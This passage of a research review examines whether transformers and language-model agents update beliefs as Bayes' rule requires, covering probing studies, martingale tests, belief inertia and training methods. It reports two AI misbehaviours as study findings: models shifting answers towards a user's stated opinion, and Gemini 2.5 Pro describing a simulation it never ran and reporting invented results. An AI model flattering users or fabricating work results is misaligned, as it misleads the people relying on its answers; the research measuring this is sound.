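The hidden-state transformer was trained on sequences of 20 observations. Its error rose to 0.0125 bits on sequences of 30 and 0.029 bits on sequences of 50, with no sudden jump after observation 20. This suggests that it learned an update it could keep applying. A variant without attention in its last two layers had an error of only 0.0016 bits at the training length, but 0.56 bits at 30 observations and 1.79 bits at 50. For scale, the maximum entropy over five states is 2.32 bits. A network can therefore look Bayesian at the training length without having learned a method that extends to longer sequences.

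### Which architectures succeed

Agarwal and colleagues divide belief updating into three operations. *Accumulation* combines evidence about something fixed, such as the hidden mapping. *Transport* carries a belief forward as the state changes, which is the prediction step of the Bayes filter. *Binding* retrieves an earlier item by its content. To test binding, they gave each network 16 pairs of symbols, then one symbol from a pair, and tested whether it output the other.

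They compared transformers with LSTMs, plain feed-forward networks that receive the whole history as a single input, and Mamba, a newer recurrent design in which the current input controls what the memory keeps.

| Architecture | Accumulation: error in bits | Transport: error in bits | Binding: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
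| Feed-forward | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

The transformer's transport error in this comparison is about 650 times the 0.000075 bits reported earlier for a transformer optimised for the task, although the two have nearly the same number of parameters. A network's error therefore depends heavily on the details of its design and training. In the same comparison, Mamba had half the transformer's transport error, but it also had more parameters.

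The LSTM may have failed at transport because it didn't remember the rules, which were new in every sequence. Its failure therefore doesn't show that LSTMs can't carry out the prediction step. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that different training might narrow the gaps. Also, not every test isolates a kind of Bayesian reasoning. The binding test involves no uncertainty about the answer, and a network given a new input in the mapping task only has to know which outputs have already appeared.

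The paper presents its results as the first empirical proof that neural sequence models can compute exact posteriors. Mikulik and colleagues had already found a very close match in LSTMs five years earlier, so the paper's new contributions are its harder tasks and its comparison of architectures.

### Reading beliefs from activations

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) looked for belief states in a transformer's *residual stream*, the list of numbers that the transformer keeps for each position in its input and that every layer reads and modifies. The researchers trained a transformer on sequences from a process with three hidden states. An observer's belief about which state the process is in consists of three probabilities that sum to 1, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners. Each new symbol moves the point.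 For this process, the points that an exact Bayesian can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

They then fitted a linear map from the residual stream to the exact beliefs, and its outputs formed nearly the same fractal. The transformer had been trained only to predict the next symbol, without access to the hidden states. The match improved as the prediction loss fell during training.

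A belief state can contain more than the next prediction requires, because two different beliefs may give the next symbol the same probabilities but give later symbols different ones. In a process with such beliefs, the researchers still found the full belief geometry, but it was spread over several layers instead of in the last one. It makes sense that the network keeps the difference between these beliefs, since discarding it would make predictions worse later in the sequence.

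The fractal is stronger evidence than a successful translation would be, because a linear map can't recover as much from a random memory as the flexible translators of Mikulik and colleagues could. But the fractal still doesn't show that the network's predictions depend on the belief. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the predictions change as they should.

### Two modes of task inference

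Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) ran such a test in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*. They trained small transformers on three kinds of sequences: rolls of biased dice, noisy examples of a linear relation, and sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. In the simplest version, each network saw three tasks, such as three dice with different biases.

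Averaging the network's activations over many long sequences from one task, then subtracting the overall average, gave a *task vector*, a direction in the activations associated with that task. For shorter sequences, the activations were approximately a weighted average of the three task vectors, plus a part that encoded the latest symbol. The weights in this average closely followed the exact posterior over the tasks.

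The researchers then replaced these weights with randomly chosen ones and compared the network's predictions with those of a Bayesian using the new weights. The KL divergence fell from 0.11 to 0.03 nats for the dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 nats for the symbol sequences. The predictions therefore depend on the weights in roughly the way Bayes' rule requires.

Yan and colleagues also tested networks on tasks that were absent from training. They gave three major tasks 90% of the training data and divided the rest among a varying number of minor ones. With few minor tasks, the network treated a new task as a mixture of the training tasks. With many, it learned to estimate the new task directly from statistics of the sequence, such as how often each face of a die had come up. In the coin example, a network using the first method would predict heads with probability 0.4 for a fair coin, while one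 using the second would predict about 0.5.

The two modes use different parts of the activations. When the researchers removed the part containing the task vectors for the dice, the network lost more than 100% of the benefit it had gained from context on the major tasks, but only 12% of the benefit on new ones. When they removed a second part, nearly at right angles to the first, the network lost 96% of the benefit on new tasks and 4% on the major ones.

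The second mode resembles Bayesian inference with a broad prior over all possible tasks. The training data contain only a finite list of tasks, so a network that minimised its training loss perfectly would use only the first mode. The second mode appeared when each minor task had little data. When Yan and colleagues kept the amount of data per minor task fixed, it did not appear over the range they could test, and longer training delayed its appearance. The network can therefore handle new tasks because it does not reach the exact posterior for its training distribution.

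Task vectors also don't exist for every kind of sequence. The researchers hid strings of balanced brackets in random symbols, so the possible next symbols depended on brackets arbitrarily far back. The network kept a record of the whole string of brackets so far instead of condensing it into a simple summary.

### The claim that transformers are Bayesian networks

Coppola (2026), in *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, makes the much broader claim that a transformer with any weights is a Bayesian network, provided its internal units use the sigmoid function, which converts log-odds into probabilities. Each layer then carries out one round of *belief propagation*, a method that repeatedly updates each variable's probability using messages from its neighbours.

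Belief propagation combines independent messages by multiplying their odds. With a prior of 0.5, messages of 0.8 and 0.4 give odds of $4 \times 0.67 = 2.67$, or a probability of 0.73. A sigmoid unit can do this by adding the log-odds, but a unit in an arbitrary network may weight the messages differently. If it counts the first message three times and ignores the second, it outputs 0.985. Coppola's theorem still describes this as "weighted" belief propagation, on a graph that he defines from the network's own weights. He calls the proof "definitional" and has checked it with Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

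Such a check establishes only that the conclusion follows from the definitions, not that the variables in the graph stand for anything in the world or that the network weighs evidence correctly. Because the theorem covers random weights, it can't be used to tell a good belief from a bad one. Coppola's second theorem is more restrictive and more informative. Under it, a sigmoid transformer produces exact posteriors for all inputs only if its weights take a specific form that almost no possible transformer has. Exactness also requires a graph without loops.

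Most transformers in use don't have sigmoid units of this kind. In Coppola's experiment, a small transformer learned to compute probabilities for graphs with two variables, with an average error of 0.00075. He notes that because it used ReLU instead of sigmoid, its internal steps need not match those in the proof.

### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

In 2022, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed that in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from its prompt, is implicit Bayesian inference. Each document in the training text has a hidden concept, such as its subject and format, and a model that infers the concept can better predict the words that follow. If a prompt lists several countries with their capitals, each pair is evidence for the concept "country, capital", which the model applies to the next country.

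Prompts made of unrelated examples pose a difficulty for this explanation because they don't look like ordinary documents. The jump from one example to the next may be very improbable under every concept. Xie and colleagues proved that an ideal predictor can still identify the concept as the number of examples grows, if the examples distinguish it from the alternatives strongly enough to outweigh the misleading jumps. Their proof assumes that a particular kind of hidden-state process generates the training documents.

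Success on small closed tasks makes this explanation more plausible because it shows that ordinary training can produce a transformer that updates almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires, but it doesn't show that a large language model does so. Nobody knows the distribution of tasks in internet text, so the model's predictions can't be compared with an exact posterior. A large model also can't reach the minimum of its loss over all text, and most prompts are rare or new, where the loss constrains the model least. Developers then usually train the model further on human ratings or rewards, objectives that the derivation doesn't cover.

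Yan and colleagues found some of the same patterns in existing language models. In one test, they gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct statements by one of three imaginary people. The weight on that person's vector rose from 1/3 with no statements to 0.95 with 128. If the weight is a probability and the evidence accumulated steadily, each statement multiplied the odds by only about 1.03. Without an exact posterior for comparison, nobody can tell whether the model updated too little. Yan and colleagues call the evidence from these models qualitative, and they did not intervene on the models' activations.

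### The martingale tests

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found a way to test whether large models are Bayesian without knowing their priors. If the order of the observations carries no information, as with tosses of one coin, a Bayesian's probability for the next observation has the martingale property for any prior.

Suppose a language model is given a record of seven heads in ten tosses and assigns heads a probability of 0.667 on the next toss, as a Bayesian who began with every bias equally likely would. The Bayesian's probability would then move to 0.692 after a head or 0.615 after a tail, but the model's moves to 0.75 or 0.60. Weighted by the model's own probabilities for the next toss, its two updated predictions average 0.70. No prior over the coin's bias can produce these predictions, because under any such prior the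 average would equal the current prediction of 0.667.

Falck and colleagues reported violations of this kind in three experiments. They also found that the models' uncertainty didn't shrink as it should with more data. Quadrupling the number of coin tosses, for example, should roughly halve the uncertainty about the coin's bias. They concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

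The conclusion depends on which hypotheses the model may have. A model that predicts one symbol at a time always defines a single probability distribution over whole sequences, and its probability for the toss after next is, by definition, the average of its later predictions. The model in the example therefore gives heads a probability of 0.667 on the eleventh toss and 0.70 on the twelfth. These probabilities are inconsistent if the coin stays the same, but a Bayesian could hold both if they suspected that the coin was changing or that a person had made up the sequence. The tests thus count against Bayesian updating about a fixed coin but don't rule out Bayesian updating under other hypotheses. This defense is open to the earlier objection that a Bayesian account can fit anything, and it doesn't help a user who needs the model to treat ten patients' results the same in any order.

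Later work offers narrower defences. In 2025, Ritwik Gupta and colleagues reported that language models predicting biased coin tosses often started from poor priors but then updated broadly as Bayes' rule requires. Leon Chlon and colleagues argued in the same year that the violations come from *positional encodings*, the signals that mark each symbol's position in a transformer's input. On their account, a model's predictions are close to Bayesian when averaged over different orders of the same examples, but not for any single order. A user could approximate that average by shuffling the examples several times, though this takes more computation. The averaged prediction would no longer depend on the order of the examples, but it could still violate the martingale property when a new example arrived.

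## How language-model agents depart from Bayes' rule

Coin-toss tests examine how a language model predicts the next symbol in a sequence. An agent built on such a model must also revise its beliefs about people, objects and hypotheses. To check whether it revises them correctly, researchers must first decide what counts as its belief.

### Reading a model's belief

Researchers can measure a model's belief by asking it to state a probability, by reading the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens (the words or pieces of words it generates), or by inferring the belief from its choices. These methods can give different results. A model might write that rain has a 70% chance, give the token "yes" a probability of 95% when asked whether it will rain, and then plan a picnic, which suggests it expects dry weather.

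A model's measured departure from Bayes' rule can depend heavily on how it is asked for probabilities. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked models for a prior, two likelihoods and a posterior, then used the first three to calculate what the posterior should have been under Bayes' rule. GPT-4o mini's posteriors had a root-mean-square error of 0.20 when it answered in percentages and 0.42 when it was asked how many times out of ten it would call the statement true. For Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, the errors were 0.26 and 0.51.

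When a model writes down its beliefs, it can leave out information it could otherwise use. In *Theory of Space*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models explore simulated rooms and write maps of what they had found. More accurate maps went with better answers to questions about the rooms (correlations between 0.42 and 0.65). But requiring the models to write out a map before answering made their answers slightly worse.

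### Updates that are too small

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, used token probabilities. In one of their examples, a model continues the sentence "My favourite author is" with either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading social observers. The researchers recorded the probability of each author with and without the evidence, and the probability of the evidence given each author. For two options $c_1$ and $c_2$ and evidence $x$, they then compared

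$$\Delta_{\text{expected}} = \log\frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)} \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta_{\text{observed}} = \log\frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} - \log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}.$$

By the odds form of Bayes' rule, the change in a model's odds between two options should equal the change implied by the likelihoods it assigns to the evidence under each option. The *Bayesian coherence coefficient* is the correlation between these two changes, here across 6,460 combinations of options, evidence and preceding conversation.

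| Model family | Parameters (billions) | Coherence coefficient | Slope of observed on expected updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| GPT-2 | 1.61 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3 | 8.03 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.77 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Larger models were more coherent. Across the five families tested, the coefficient had a 0.91 correlation with the logarithm of the parameter count. All the models had only been pre-trained on text, not trained further to act as assistants, and none had more than about 15 billion parameters.

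The slope measures the size of the updates. It should be 1, but it was below 0.5 for every model in the table. With a slope of 0.46, evidence that should multiply the odds by four multiplies them by only about 1.9. The correlation can't reveal this, because a model that always moved its log-odds by exactly half the right amount would still have a correlation of 1. These small updates resemble the conservatism that Edwards found in people judging bags of poker chips.

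Part of the shortfall may come from the measurement. The probability of a sentence depends on its wording as well as its content, which adds noise to the expected updates. This noise lowers the slope even if the model updates correctly. Imran and colleagues found lower slopes when the evidence sentences were less probable, but did not establish the cause.

### Drift towards the opening opinion

A model can also change its belief while it reasons, without receiving any new evidence. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether the direction of this change was predictable. They had GPT-4o read each model's reasoning and rate the belief it expressed from 0 to 1, so their measure is neither a stated probability nor a token probability. They then fitted the line

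$$b_{\text{later}} - b_{\text{earlier}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, b_{\text{earlier}}$$

across many questions. The slope $\beta_1$ is the *Martingale Score*. By the martingale property, it should be zero. If it is 0.1, a belief that starts at 0.9 rises by 0.08 more, on average, than one that starts at 0.1. The published scores are for a single reasoning step, so the drift can add up over a long answer.

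The researchers tested six models with three kinds of instructions on three sets of questions. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. The scores averaged 0.037 on forecasts of real events, 0.086 on whether a conference should accept a paper, and 0.103 on opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to challenge their views. Telling the models to think critically made almost no difference. But when two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, 12 of the 18 scores were negative, and none differed reliably from zero.

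In forecasting, stronger drift went with lower accuracy. Where the score was near zero, the Brier score was slightly below 0.25, the penalty for always answering 50%. Where the score was about 0.04, the Brier score was above 0.25. He et al. could not show the same link for the conference papers, and the forum's questions have no agreed answers to measure accuracy against. They attribute the lower forecasting accuracy to drift, but a comparison between different models and prompts can't establish this.

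Predictable drift also isn't always irrational. The martingale property concerns the change an agent expects under its own probabilities. Over a set of real questions, the average change will be zero only if the opening beliefs are calibrated. If a model first assigns 0.7 to statements that are true 90% of the time, good reasoning should raise its confidence, and the score will be positive. The lower accuracy makes this explanation less likely in forecasting, but it could still apply to the other questions. The true drift may also be stronger than the scores suggest, because if GPT-4o rates an opening belief too high, its next rating will tend to be lower, which reduces the score.

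### Shifts towards the user's opinion

A model that changes its answer to agree with a user may be flattering the user or treating the opinion as evidence. To tell these apart, Atwell and colleagues used three versions of each prompt. The first gave no opinion, the second said that a named person believed an outcome would occur, and the third replaced that person with "I". They asked models for percentage estimates on how conversations would end, whether actions were moral, and whether behaviour was acceptable in a given country. If an opinion is equally good evidence whoever holds it, the second and third versions should produce the same answer.

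| Model | Change in log-odds from a third party's opinion | Further change if the opinion is the user's | What 60% becomes after the further change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 83% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 74% |
| Mistral, 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 68% |
| Phi-4, 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 62% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 62% |

All six models moved further towards the user's opinion than towards the third party's. Four fifths of GPT-4o mini's total shift of 0.40 also occurred when the opinion was a third party's, so a test without the third-party prompt would greatly overstate its sycophancy. The comparison assumes that users know no more than third parties, which is reasonable for these prompts, but a real user asking about their own negotiation often does know more.

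Atwell and colleagues also report that sycophancy increases error when a model has already updated too far and usually reduces it when the model has updated too little. This follows almost entirely from how they sorted the cases, since raising a belief that is too high must increase its error, while raising one that is too low brings it closer to the right value unless it overshoots. Over all cases, adding the user's opinion changed the typical error by between −0.03 and +0.06. Errors already ranged from 0.20 to 0.45 without any opinion in the prompt, so sycophancy accounts for little of these models' inconsistency.

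### Agents compared with an exact Bayesian

A model could do well on the tests so far by being consistent with itself. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) also includes a task with an external right answer, in which an agent chooses experiments and updates its beliefs after each one.

Researchers first tested whether models' probabilities obeyed basic laws of probability by asking about future events. For example, a model should give the same probability to two wordings of one question, and it should not consider a film more likely to score at least 95% with critics than at least 90%. When the researchers asked related questions in separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B mostly broke each law in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked the questions in one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and one scenario in 30 for Gemma. Models can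 therefore keep their answers consistent when they can see their earlier ones, but an agent that starts a new chat for each question loses this advantage.

The main task, ProteinWorld, uses fictional proteins so that a model can't rely on what it learned in training. Each world has eight kinds of protein, eight hidden attributes and six possible experiments. The prompt gives the prior, the distribution of each attribute for each protein, and how each experiment's result depends on the attributes. After every experiment, the model outputs a probability for each protein. The researchers did 40 runs, using each protein as the true one once in each of five worlds.

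The researchers compared each model with two Bayesian references. The first applied Bayes' rule to the results the model had obtained, so the KL divergence of its belief from the model's stated belief measures only errors in updating. The second also chose its own experiments, so the difference between the probabilities that it and the model gave the true protein measures the combined effect of bad updates and bad choices of experiment. The KL divergence heavily penalises ruling out a hypothesis too early. The researchers replaced zeros with one in a million to keep it finite, but assigning zero to a protein that should have 0.25 still adds about 3.1 nats.

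They also used a version of Twenty Questions in which the model had to identify an animal. Nobody can specify the correct probability of every answer for every animal, so the reference used the model's own probabilities. A model that assigned a probability near 1 to penguins being able to fly could still score perfectly if it used that probability consistently.

Without reasoning, all five models tested (Phi-4, Qwen 2.5 32B, Qwen 3.6 35B and two sizes of Gemma 4) did badly on both tasks. They diverged widely from the Bayesian posterior after only a few experiments. By the end, the reference that chose its own experiments assigned the true answer over 30 percentage points more probability than any of the models. In Twenty Questions, some of the weaker models ended with almost no probability on the right animal.

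A smaller example with four proteins illustrates a typical error. A measurement of −1.47 is 29 times as likely for Xylocorein as for Nebulase and almost impossible for the other two. Since the proteins start out equally likely, the correct posteriors are 0.967 for Xylocorein and 0.033 for Nebulase. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave 0.643 and 0.357. It ranked the proteins correctly and excluded the right two, but it put the odds at 1.8 to 1 instead of 29 to 1. With reasoning, it wrote out the likelihood of the measurement for each protein, applied Bayes' rule and got 0.967.

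Reasoning helped all three models that had a reasoning mode. In ProteinWorld, their divergence stayed close to zero however many experiments they ran, and Gemma 4 31B gave the true protein as much probability as the reference did. Reasoning helped less in Twenty Questions, where only Gemma 4 31B remained mostly consistent, and only for up to ten questions.

Filbry and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors in ProteinWorld to arithmetic, based on reading a selection of reasoning traces rather than counting errors. The models set up the problem correctly but sometimes miscalculated a likelihood, or ran out of reasoning budget and reported a partly updated answer. They also used thousands of tokens rechecking answers that were already correct, which would require a lot of computation for an agent that updates many times.

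### When there is no formula to apply

In a harder version of ProteinWorld, dependencies between the attributes mean that the likelihood has no formula and has to be estimated by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for simulation without help. In one example with two experimental results, its answers varied widely with the tools and instructions it was given.

| Protein | Bayesian reference | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
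|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

When the model could only reason and had no way to run a simulation, it described running one and reported invented results. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it reasoned from the average value of each attribute and ignored the variation around it. It therefore gave zero probability to two proteins that should have had a combined probability of 0.42, and under Bayes' rule no later evidence could raise their probability above zero. When it could run Python, it wrote a program that drew a million random samples for each protein, and it came close to the reference. Across all runs, access to code brought both the divergence and the loss in performance close to zero. Gemma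 4 31B didn't invent simulation results in the same situation, so not all reasoning models fail this way.

These results show that some models can calculate a posterior when given a complete and correct world model. An agent in an unfamiliar building or laboratory has to work out for itself which hypotheses to consider and how likely the evidence is under each. Twenty Questions is closer to that situation, but its reference can't be used to detect a mistaken likelihood.

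### Beliefs that persist after the world changes

Agents must also give up beliefs that were once correct. In Theory of Space, models explored three rooms containing twelve objects. Zhang and colleagues then moved or turned four of the objects and had the models explore again. In one version the models received written descriptions, and in the other, images of the same layouts. The researchers measured the models' beliefs from the written maps.

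| Measure | GPT-5.2, text | Gemini 3 Pro, text | GPT-5.2, images | Gemini 3 Pro, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turned objects still recorded as facing the old way | 5.5% | 7.9% | 68.9% | 51.1% |
| Pull towards a moved object's old position (0 is none, 100 is complete) | 12.5 | 5.7 | 34.7 | 14.4 |
| Score for identifying which objects had turned | 97.9 | 98.7 | 14.3 | 23.9 |
| Score for identifying which objects had moved | 98.4 | 98.8 | 68.0 | 82.5 |

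Zhang and colleagues call the tendency to keep an outdated belief *belief inertia*. They measured it by checking whether the error in the model's new belief pointed back to where the model had previously placed the object, and they gave less weight to beliefs that had moved far from that place.

With images, much of the inertia about direction may be a failure of perception. On first seeing an object, GPT-5.2 recorded its direction correctly only 34% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 44%, while guessing among the four directions would be right 25% of the time. If a model can't tell which way a chair is facing, it has no usable evidence that the chair has turned, and a Bayesian in its place would also keep the old belief. Position is a fairer test because the models perceived it much better. Inertia about position was weaker than inertia about direction, but it was still stronger with images than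 with text.

The maps also got worse when nothing in the rooms had changed. At each step of the initial exploration, the researchers checked whether the model's record of each object it had already seen was at least as accurate as before. Positions passed about 68% of these checks for both models with text, but 56% for GPT-5.2 and 62% for Gemini 3 Pro with images. The models often replaced a correct position with a wrong one while updating the rest of the map.

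### What happens when an agent ignores an observation

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) examines how outdated beliefs persist in agents working in ALFWorld, a text-only simulation of household tasks. In one case, an agent reads that there is a knife on the table in front of it, then reasons that it still needs to find a knife and looks elsewhere.

To measure a belief at any moment, the researchers added a yes-or-no question to the agent's history $h$, such as "Is the key currently in the box?" They then compared the model's raw scores $\ell$ for the tokens "yes" and "no":

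$$\beta(h) = \big[\ell_{\text{yes}}(h) - \ell_{\text{no}}(h)\big] - \big[\ell_{\text{yes}}(\varnothing) - \ell_{\text{no}}(\varnothing)\big].$$

The second bracket is the same difference computed with an empty history. Subtracting it removes any general tendency to answer that question with "yes" or "no".

One study examined 100 cases in which an agent had ignored an observation. The agent had no strong belief about the fact in question before it acted, but it formed a strong, incorrect belief after acting and before seeing the result. The observation then moved that belief slightly toward the truth, but on average not far enough to correct it. In Bayes filter terms, the prediction step made the agent confident of something false, and the correction step was too weak to reverse it.

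Wang and colleagues selected cases in which the agents had ignored the evidence, so it is unsurprising that the beliefs remained wrong, and the results can't be used to estimate how often belief inertia occurs. They do provide new information about when the mistake arises. When the researchers added a description of the true state to the history, the agents formed correct beliefs and completed more tasks. This suggests that the agents could choose good actions once their beliefs were right, though the added description may have contained more information than the observation they had ignored.

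### Which departures shrink in newer models

No study has tested a series of old and new models for all of these errors, and the existing comparisons measure belief in different ways.

| Departure | Effect of newer, larger or reasoning models |
|---|---|
| Under-reaction to evidence | Smaller in most larger models and nearly absent with reasoning when the prompt supplies the likelihoods, but still marked for visual evidence |
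| Over-reaction to opinions or evidence | Least extra weight on the user's opinion in GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but a reasoning model still ruled out proteins too early without code |
| Drift without evidence | Weaker in one reasoning model, but still present |
| Dependence on wording | Much smaller within one chat, but common across separate chats |
| Dependence on order | Not tested in these studies |

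The evidence on drift comes from two models by the same company. On the forum's opinions, DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason, had an average Martingale Score of 0.05, compared with 0.10 for DeepSeek V3. On forecasts, R1 scored 0.03 and V3 scored 0.05. Because He and colleagues did not systematically study models trained to reason, the difference may have other causes. Filbry and colleagues cite earlier findings that the weight models give to evidence depends on its position in the prompt, but they did not test whether reasoning reduces this effect.

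Reasoning made beliefs much more accurate in ProteinWorld, but on open-ended questions, step-by-step reasoning usually moved a model's beliefs towards its initial opinion. In ProteinWorld, the prompt contains every likelihood, so reasoning is a calculation the model can check. On a question such as whether a war will end this year, the model has to produce its own arguments and decide how strongly each one counts. If it mostly thinks of arguments for its first answer and treats them as a fair sample, it will become more confident in that answer even if its arithmetic is correct.

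## Training and equipping language models to update better

Designers have tried to correct these errors mainly by training a model to imitate a Bayesian reasoner, moving the update into a separate program, or having the model write down its beliefs and revise them. A fourth approach revises the agent's rules about how the world works. Bayes' rule needs a likelihood for every piece of evidence, and wrong likelihoods produce wrong beliefs even when the rule is applied correctly, so each method's accuracy depends heavily on where it gets its likelihoods.

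| Method | What changes the belief | Source of the likelihoods |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating a Bayesian | The model, after further training | Designers write them for the training task, and the model must supply its own elsewhere |
| External filter | A program that applies Bayes' rule | Designers who know how the environment works |
| Belief in prose | The model, which rewrites its summary and probability | Never stated |
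| Bayes' rule with elicited likelihoods | A formula | The model's ratings of the evidence |
| Tested rules | A program that counts successes and failures | None, only fixed thresholds |

### Training on a Bayesian's choices

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) had language models act as flight-booking assistants. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user and then learns which one the user chose. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and cost. Each of the 624 possible users has fixed preferences that the model has to infer. After each round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of three flights, where random guessing would be right a third of the time.

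An exact Bayesian model that began by treating every set of preferences as equally likely was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. The eight language models scored between 37% and 58% after five rounds, and most improved little after the first. Asking them to reason step by step or giving them 30 rounds made no meaningful difference. Human volunteers, who played the assistant for 48 of the users, improved from 39% to 47%.

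The researchers then fine-tuned three of the smaller models on ten conversations per user. In one version of the conversations, the assistant always recommended the flight the user would choose. In the other, the assistant was the exact Bayesian, which often recommended the wrong flight in the early rounds.

| Accuracy after round 1 → round 5 | Original | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian's choices |
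|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

Training a model on the Bayesian's guesses works better than training it on correct answers, even though some of the guesses are wrong. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a model trained on the guesses learns to stay uncertain and keep updating. Noise in the training data could also explain the difference. Suppose the conversation so far implies that the user will choose the three flights with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The Bayesian always recommends the first flight, but that is the correct answer only half the time, and nothing in the conversation explains why the user chooses a different flight the other half. With unlimited data, a model trained on correct answers should learn those probabilities and so make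 the same recommendation, but with only ten conversations per user, the Bayesian's choices are easier to learn from.

The improvement carried over to tasks the language models hadn't trained on, including hotel recommendations and web shopping with real products. This transfer is the method's main attraction, because an exact Bayesian model of web shopping is hard to write. Without one, better recommendations there can't establish that a language model's beliefs match a correct posterior. Even for flights, the training data contain only the Bayesian model's choices, not its probabilities. The trained models chose the same flight as the Bayesian model about 80% of the time, which supports the claim that they behave more like it but doesn't show what mechanism produces the behavior.

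The teacher's likelihoods are correct because the researchers designed the users. The teacher checks only whether each set of preferences is compatible with the user's choice. A real traveler might pick a flight by mistake, or for a reason outside the four features, and this test would then permanently rule out that traveler's true preferences. The language models are also old and fairly small, and none had the reasoning training that brought newer models close to the exact posterior in ProteinWorld.

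### A filter outside the model

The Belief-State Engine leaves the model unchanged and updates beliefs for it. Chattopadhayay and Halder tested it on the Tiger problem with GPT-4o. Each agent received one report before its first move, and the episode ended when the agent opened a door. One agent received only the latest report, one kept its belief in prose, and one received only the posterior from the engine.

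| Measure (40 episodes) | Latest report only | Belief in prose | External filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which the agent found the reward | 32 (80%) | 32 (80%) | 38 (95%) |
| Average number of times it listened again | 0 | 0 | 1.45 |
| Average return | −12.0 | −12.0 | 3.1 |
| 95% interval for the return | −25.8 to 1.8 | −25.8 to 1.8 | −4.4 to 8.2 |

The researchers instructed every agent to choose the action with the highest expected immediate reward. With reports that are 85% accurate, this means waiting to open a door until one side leads by two reports. An agent that always did so would listen another 1.7 times on average and succeed in 97% of episodes, so the agent with the filter came close to following the instruction. The other two agents always opened a door immediately.

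However, the prompts never told those two agents that the reports were 85% accurate. If the accuracy had been 95%, the instruction would have favored opening a door after one report, with an expected reward of 4.5 compared with −1 for listening. The agent with the filter therefore benefited from knowing the accuracy as well as from the calculation, and the experiment can't separate the two benefits. A fairer test would tell every agent the accuracy. The belief recorded for the agent with prose is also suspect. It was 50%, but the agent succeeded far more often than a coin toss would, so it must have used the report. The researchers recorded any belief they couldn't extract from the text as 50%, which may explain the discrepancy.

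Chattopadhayay and Halder write that the filter's interval for the return is the only one that excludes zero, but in their table it includes zero. Meeting the tiger scores 110 less than finding the reward, so one more failure in 40 episodes would have lowered the average by 2.75, almost to zero. When they reran the same setup for 25 episodes, the agent succeeded in 84% of them and its average return was −9.2.

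They also ran only two of the six planned baselines. They left out both classical planners and the agents that reason step by step or keep the full history of reports, which are the natural alternatives to a filter. The abstract mentions all six baselines and a successful replication with an open-weights model, but according to the paper's account of its experiments, they did not run the replication.

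A further test removed the correction step, so the posterior stayed at 50% whatever the agent heard. In 23 of 25 episodes, the agent was still listening when time ran out. The model evidently acts on the posterior it receives, so it would also act on a wrong one.

The second task was a simulated attack on a network of six machines, each either vulnerable or not, which gives 64 possible states. An agent could scan a machine, with some chance of a false result, or try to exploit it. The average returns were −5.4 for the agent with only the latest observation, −2.8 for the filter and 7.9 for prose, but the intervals were too wide to rank the three.

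The filter's model of this task was incomplete because it treated scans as the only evidence, so the posterior didn't change when an exploit succeeded or failed. After a failure, the agent's next prompt was the same as before except for the steps remaining, and nothing in it discouraged another attempt on the same machine. An agent that could see its own history could have taken the failure into account. Hiding the history is safe only if the filter's model covers everything relevant in that history.

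The paper proves that a model given only the posterior will choose its actions as a function of the posterior. The model will therefore behave the same way after two histories that lead to the same belief, but this doesn't guarantee good choices. In the network task, the agent that received only the latest observation was the most consistent of the three by this standard but had the lowest average return.

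### Letting the model ask what is uncertain

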